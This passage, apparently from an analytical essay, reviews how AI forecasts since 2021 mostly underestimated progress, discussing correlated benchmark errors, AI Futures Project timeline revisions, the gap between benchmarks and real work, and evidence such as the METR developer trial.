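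Most forecasting errors since 2021, including the largest, came from expecting progress to be too slow. Todd (2026) found the same pattern in the most recent scoring, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done better but still expected too little, and Todd's own numbers for the end of 2026 were also too low. He thought it was mainly the leaders of AI companies who had been too optimistic, and "only a little". But he also estimated that what they promise in six months takes six to 18. If it takes 18, progress is a third as fast as promised, which is a larger error than that of *AI 2027*.

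These results are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so a forecaster who failed to foresee it would get all four questions wrong. Several groups were also forecasting the same scores. The size of the errors is misleading too. When the best score is already 6.9 percent, a forecast of 12.7 percent can be at most six points too high, but it can be 87 points too low.

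Even so, neither a low starting score nor a general distrust of new technology explains why the results so often fell on the same side of the median. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters expected these machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but they captured 0.01 million.

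The correction since 2021 has been uneven. Steinhardt and the respondents to the 2025 survey, who followed the benchmarks closely, came close to the right scores. The larger panel of experts still gave forecasts for programming that were too low in December 2025. Close attention did not always help. One forecaster who followed the field closely made a forecast of time horizons in January 2026 that already looked clearly too conservative by early March (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

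The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has also revised its forecasts in both directions. At the end of 2025 it expected slower progress than it had at the start of the year. But in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the project's dates slightly earlier again. None of these dates has arrived, so it is not yet known whether the revisions made the forecasts more accurate.

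### Benchmarks and open-ended work

Benchmarks, like Go and Dota 2, are easier for a program to master than most jobs because the program gets a definite score, and its developers can test it as often as they like and train it on similar problems. RE-Bench was meant to measure research engineering, but Epoch AI noted that the benchmark's tasks give clear feedback and are much tidier than real research, which can involve millions of lines of code. A program could therefore match an expert on RE-Bench and still be unable to do the expert's job.

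There is some direct evidence of such a gap. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to complete tasks with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. The median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff, by contrast, was that AI had doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project pointed out that even this would make AI research as a whole much less than twice as fast, because researchers also have to wait for computing power. The staff were judging their own productivity with newer tools, so their estimate does not contradict the trial, but only the trial measured the effect.

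A definite score does not guarantee fast progress, though. Adversarial CIFAR-10 and SWE-bench Verified both have one, but programs improved on them more slowly than forecasters expected, even though several companies worked hard on SWE-bench Verified. Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than almost anyone in the 2025 survey predicted, although customers pay for help with messy real work. This growth shows that people found the programs worth buying, but not that the programs could do a whole job unaided.

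Open-ended achievements are also harder to score. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems, and its author assumed the prediction had failed, but found on a closer look that the answer was less clear.
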